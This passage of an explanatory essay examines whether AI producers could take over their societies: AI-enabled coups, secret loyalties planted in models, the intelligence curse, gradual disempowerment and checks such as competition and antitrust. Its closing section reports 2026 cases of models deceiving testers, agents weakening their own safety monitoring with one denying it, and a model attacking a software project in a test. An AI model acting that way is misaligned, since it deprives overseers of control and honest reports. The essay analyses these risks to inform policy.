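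This looks safer than MAIM because it doesn't require a government to judge correctly when a rival's research has become intolerable. But it would be expensive, and it would fail if the leader's weapons improved faster than anyone could prepare for them. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also rejects threats of preventive war and combines resilience with mutual restraint.

### Is China racing for AGI?

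The evidence is mixed on whether China is trying to reach AGI first, an assumption behind many American arguments for speed. CNAS reports that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not, and may never be, the guiding aim for Chinese AI developers that it is in Silicon Valley. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes developers pursuing other kinds of progress, partly because of government policy and partly because they lack resources. China's national AI plan of August 2025 set targets for AI use by people and businesses of 70 per cent by 2027 and 90 per cent by 2030.

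The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", which adds to the confusion. But some Chinese companies say plainly that they want to build AGI. The Chinese military has also thought about what AGI could do. In January 2025, its official newspaper published an article by two scholars at the National Defence University, who warned readers to guard against a surprise attack by an enemy with AGI.

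Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China might be content to come second. It could let American companies pay for the expensive discoveries, copy or steal the results, and try to put them to better use. This strategy would fit China's emphasis on adoption and the small gap between American models and the best Chinese open-weight ones. It would also give Beijing a reason to leave American data centres alone, since disrupting them could prevent the discoveries it wanted to copy.

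If China's leaders came to believe Aschenbrenner, they would have less reason to be patient, because they would expect second place to mean subjugation. Rendall and colleagues therefore warn that if the United States races, it could provoke the Chinese effort it fears. But the two countries' leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

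## Could the producers of AI take over their own societies?

The main obstacle for an AI producer that wanted to rule its own country would be that governing takes many people, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. A government needs soldiers to carry out orders, officials to run ministries, workers to keep the economy going, and taxpayers to pay for it all.

In March 1920 several thousand soldiers seized Berlin on behalf of Wolfgang Kapp, a right-wing politician, and the elected government fled. Civil servants ignored Kapp's orders, the central bank refused him money, and millions of workers went on strike. He gave up after four days.

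Refusing orders does not always stop rulers, because they don't need everyone to obey, only enough people. In 1989 the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing, but other commanders obeyed, and Xu went to prison.

People can also give a plot away. Suppose a coup needs 20 accomplices, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of warning someone. The chance that none of them does is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 per cent. If AI could do the work of 17 of them, leaving only three, that chance would rise to about 73 per cent.

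Researchers have described three ways AI could remove this check. A small group could seize power suddenly, governments and companies could stop investing in people they no longer need, or people could lose influence gradually without anyone planning it.

### A sudden seizure of power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that a very small group, or even one person, could use advanced AI to take over a country, including an established democracy. They describe three routes:

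- A president or general could replace officials and soldiers with AI that obeys only them.
- The head of an AI project could give its systems a secret loyalty. Military robots might pass every security test and later take part in a coup.
- A few people in an AI company or government could keep the best AI to themselves and use it for strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design until they were strong enough to take over.

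Presidents and generals could replace their soldiers with AI, but an AI company has no army. It would have to make the systems it sold to the government secretly loyal to the company, or keep its best AI to itself. A coup would also still need someone to occupy buildings and guard prisoners, and no country has yet replaced most of its soldiers with robots. But planning and hacking don't require robots, so AI could make an ordinary coup easier well before it could replace the troops.

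Copies of one AI model will mostly make the same choice about whether to obey an order, whereas soldiers decide individually and some may hesitate. Whoever trains the model therefore largely determines in advance whether all the copies obey.

AI already helps governments control protest. Carvalho's *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025) cites research showing that local governments in China bought facial-recognition systems in response to unrest. The systems reduced unrest, and the purchases also encouraged companies to improve the technology. Gomes's *AI-tocracy dynamics* models this kind of regime mathematically and finds that a deeply autocratic government can coexist with rapid AI progress if its surveillance works well. This suggests that AI can help an existing autocracy survive, but overthrowing a democracy is a different task, and nobody has yet done it with AI.

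### The intelligence curse

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that even without a coup, governments and companies would not gain much by investing in people if AI did nearly all the work. Governments now pay for schools, roads and courts partly because these make people more productive, which raises tax revenue. Companies offer good pay because they need good staff. Drago and Laine compare the loss of these incentives to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have slower growth and more poverty than countries with more varied economies.

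Suppose a year of schooling costs the government $10,000 and raises a pupil's lifetime earnings by $40,000. If the government taxes earnings at 30 per cent, it gets $12,000 back. If AI pushes wages down so far that the same year of schooling adds only $10,000 to earnings, the government gets back $3,000, and a government that cared only about revenue would close the school.

Democratic governments also care about votes. Carvalho reports that poverty among older Americans fell from 30 per cent in 1967 to 13 per cent in 2000, and that more generous state pensions can explain the whole fall. Retired people do little paid work but still vote, so a democracy can be generous to people whose labour it doesn't need.

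Pensioners are a favourable case, however, because nearly everyone hopes to become one. They also vote in a country where most other people work, so a government that cancelled an election would risk a strike like the one Kapp faced. If nobody's work mattered, voters would lose that way of defending their vote.

Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on companies made up 11.5 per cent of revenue in the average rich country in 2022. If that share rises towards what oil provides in Norway (about 30 per cent) or Saudi Arabia (75 per cent), they would take it as a sign that the curse has begun.

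The economist Carvalho explores a similar danger in an essay that presents a worst case rather than a forecast. He argues that rich and poor have always depended on each other, since even feudal lords needed peasants to grow their food. With advanced AI, a family that owned a car factory could convert it to make robots, which would farm the family's land and do its housework. The family would buy and sell much less, so the government would have little to tax.

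This danger would remain even if AI became cheap and widely available, because anyone with enough capital could still use it to manage without workers. If a few companies controlled AI, Carvalho thinks they could also threaten to cut off firms or whole countries that displeased them, but they would lose that power if AI became cheap and easy to get elsewhere.

Carvalho probably exaggerates how self-sufficient the rich could become. The family's robots would need chips, metals and spare parts from other people, and a government could tax those purchases. But the family would no longer need most of its neighbours, which is enough for Carvalho's main point.

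### What oil states show

Oil states already get much of their income without most of their people's work, so they provide a partial test of the intelligence curse. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. Both were very poor in the 1970s, when an autocrat who would rule for decades took power in each country. Between 1971 and 2010, deaths of young children per 1,000 births fell from 159 to 9 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

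Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whose comparison Drago and Laine quote, explain the difference by how threatened the rulers felt. Rulers with oil income have little economic reason to look after the population, but fear of revolt can give them a political one. When Sultan Qaboos took power in Oman in 1970, he faced an armed rebellion. If this explanation is right, AI could be worse than oil, because automated police and surveillance would reduce rulers' fear of revolt as well as their need for workers.

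Norway is the best-known exception to the resource curse. It found oil in 1969, after more than 60 years as a stable democracy with an efficient civil service and little corruption. Its government invested much of the income in a fund that now holds over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 for every Norwegian.

Norway's experience fits a wider pattern. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but countries that were already fairly democratic did not. Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, in *Institutions and the Resource Curse*, found something similar for income. Natural resources made countries poorer where institutions rewarded people for grabbing wealth, and richer where they rewarded people for producing it.

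Political scientists also disagree about whether oil harms democracy at all. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo examined data from 1800 to 2006 and found no sign that it does. They argued that earlier studies may have confused cause and effect, since a badly governed country may depend on oil because it has failed to develop the rest of its economy. Andersen and Ross replied that oil began to hold back democracy only in the 1970s, when governments took control of production from foreign companies and kept far more of the income.

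On this evidence, a long-established democracy would have a good chance of surviving a shift to AI income. The United States, where several leading AI companies are based, has had elections and independent courts for more than two centuries. But countries without AI companies would lose income tax revenue as AI replaced their workers, and would struggle to tax companies in America or China.

But oil never replaced Norway's judges, police officers and civil servants. Norway's history shows that good institutions can survive a change in where the government's money comes from. Oil states provide no evidence on whether they would also survive a change in who does the government's work.

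### Losing influence without a plot

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how people could lose control of their societies even if nobody tried to take it from them. People influence governments and companies deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also have influence because institutions need them. In the United States, wages account for about 60 per cent of the economy's output and consumer spending for about 70 per cent. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to underestimate because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

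A series of sensible decisions to rely on AI could weaken human control of companies and governments. A company that lets AI choose its suppliers and investments may beat one that waits for a manager's approval. A government may let AI draft laws because it is faster, and then need AI to explain what the laws mean. Elections could continue, but politicians might understand too little of the government's work to change it.

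If people lost their jobs to AI, the government could tax AI companies and share out the money. But citizens who depend on government payments have less leverage over the government than citizens whose taxes fund it, and the government could threaten to stop the payments.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress continues while people lose power. AI depends on power stations, chip factories and courts that enforce contracts, so if institutions broke down, AI progress might stop too. This is a good objection to scenarios that end in collapse, but a weaker one to the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, in which the economy thrives and public services improve while people have less and less say.

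People can hand work to AI without losing power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) points out that they may keep the right to make decisions, the option of replacing the AI, and institutions that can reverse the arrangement. A city that lets AI control its traffic lights can go back to timers, but a government that dismissed its tax inspectors ten years ago would find it much harder to do without AI.

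Carvalho worries that people will stop learning the skills they would need to take work back from AI. Google DeepMind's first AlphaCode performed about as well as the median entrant in programming competitions, and its successor beat 85 per cent of entrants. A student who hears this has less reason to learn to program. If fewer people learn, AI outperforms more of the next generation even without improving, and employers have more reason to use it.

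In this account the producers of AI don't take over. The head of an AI company would face the same pressure as everyone else to delegate decisions to AI, and might lose to a competitor by insisting on making them personally. Kulveit and colleagues accept that AI could concentrate power in a few people's hands, but they think those people could lose it to systems they no longer understood.

### What could stop the producers?

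Any company that wanted to rule its society would start far from that goal. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* notes that over two billion people live in electoral democracies and that no company earns as much as 1 per cent of world output.

Competition between producers also helps. A government that buys AI from several companies can use one company's models to check another's, and can switch supplier if one tries to blackmail it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend buying from several independent providers for critical systems. This protection would fail if the companies worked together, or if their models all had the same weakness.

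Governments can enforce competition. In 1911 the United States used the Sherman Antitrust Act to break up Standard Oil, which had controlled most of the country's oil refining. Carvalho points out that the act's author wanted to prevent private individuals from gaining the power of kings, whereas modern regulators worry mainly about prices and quality. He wants them to look again at who controls which companies. Suppose someone owns 51 per cent of a $100 billion company, which owns 51 per cent of ten $10 billion companies, each of which owns 51 per cent of ten $1 billion companies. That person controls companies worth $300 billion but is entitled to only about 30 per cent of their profits.

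Laws work only if governments are willing to use them. *AI's Economy and Its Political and Institutional Consequences* (2026) argues that AI's need for expensive computing has concentrated capital and given technology companies more reason to seek influence over their regulators. Carvalho also expects governments to finance and protect AI companies because of competition with China. A government that relied on a company for defence might hesitate to break it up.

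Voters still hold formal power and would do best to use it early. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that agreements to share power are feasible only before AI progress speeds up sharply. It recommends spreading data centres and chip production across democracies and keeping the most advanced AI available to many parties. Carvalho suggests choosing some legislators by lot, as ancient Athens chose members of its councils, so that ordinary people would have a direct voice in government.

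If AI takes over the work of soldiers and officials, developers could train it to refuse unlawful orders, as some soldiers and officials do now. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models that instructs them not to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Such training could be a stronger check than human conscience, because if one copy of a model refuses, the others probably will too.

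It would still be hard to rely on. After a disputed election, two people might both claim to be the lawful president, and the AI would have to choose between them or do nothing. Whoever controls the model could also retrain it to obey. Outsiders would therefore have to check how a model behaves and whether the government or company is using the version they checked. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also want auditors to look for secret loyalties, though a well-hidden one might appear only in situations the auditors hadn't thought to test.

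### Wide access and misuse

Giving more people access to powerful AI makes it harder for one group to dominate the rest. The Intelligence Curse gives the ancient example of bronze, which was so scarce that only a small elite of chariot-riding warriors could have bronze weapons, and they dominated battles. Once people learned to work iron, rulers could arm much larger armies of ordinary men, and power and wealth became less concentrated. Open-weight models spread even more easily than iron, although the chips needed to run large numbers of copies remain scarce.

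But wide access also makes misuse more likely. Suppose each organisation with unrestricted access to a very powerful AI has an independent chance of 1 in 1,000 of using it to cause a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is then 0.3 per cent with three such organisations and 63 per cent with a thousand. The risk of this kind of disaster is lowest with only one organisation, but then nobody else has comparable AI to resist it if it tries to take over.

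Experts take both dangers seriously. Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The experts gave five risks, including concentration of power and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks, more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. These figures are opinions, and a catastrophe could mean a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or the worldwide collapse of democracy.

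Legislatures, courts, auditors and rival companies could use the most capable models without restrictions, while the public used them through a service that blocked dangerous requests. This could limit misuse without leaving one group in sole control. But blocking an ability would work only until open-weight models had it too, which would take months at the recent pace.

### Owning AI and controlling it

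In the 1240s the sultan of Egypt, al-Salih Ayyub, bought large numbers of young slaves and trained them as soldiers, known as mamluks. They served him well, but a few months after he died they killed his son and took over the country. Mamluks ruled Egypt until 1517. Legally owning its best troops did not help the sultan's family once those troops stopped obeying.

An AI company owns its models and may own the data centre that runs them. Ownership gives the company the legal right to decide what the AI does, but the AI may do something else. Three cases from 2026 show that the leading companies still cannot ensure that their AI does what they decide.

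In September OpenAI shelved the planned release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. According to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026), the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. It reportedly deceived people more and had trouble keeping to its authorised tasks.

In October OpenAI described two cases in which its agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the company thought the agents might just have been too persistent, but it had no satisfying explanation.

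In a test that the AI Security Institute ran in July, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 acted harmfully towards a real software project, although the institute says no harm resulted. The institute had switched off some of the model's safeguards for the test. When researchers replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person unconnected with the test, it attacked just as often. The institute's report, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), adds that newer Claude models attacked less.

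None of these models tried to seize power, and OpenAI found the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra before releasing it. But a company planning a coup would need much more reliable AI than a company selling a coding assistant does. The plotters would have to give the AI weapons or access to vital systems, could not rehearse the whole plan, and might not get a second chance if the AI did something unexpected.

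Who gains power from a data centre full of capable AI therefore depends on whom the AI obeys:

| Whom the AI obeys | Who gains power |
|---|---|
| The owner, whatever the order | The owner, perhaps enough to take over |
| The owner, but only within the law | The owner gains wealth and influence, but can't use the AI for a coup |
| Someone who secretly altered it, such as an engineer or a spy | That person, who may own nothing |
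| Nobody | No human |

Plotters could try to make sure their AI obeys them by having engineers examine it and guards stand ready to switch it off. But these people can refuse to cooperate or warn others, and the reason for using AI was to avoid relying on such people. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups* similarly argues that a misaligned AI could more easily take power for itself, because the plotters would have to trust it to seize power and could not easily use people to control it at the same time.

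This might deter a careful plotter, though not one who was overconfident or about to lose power anyway. It also deters less as AI gets more reliable. Research that makes AI do what its owner wants reduces the danger of AI taking over, but makes a coup by the owner more practical, unless the AI would refuse to take part and outsiders can verify that it would.
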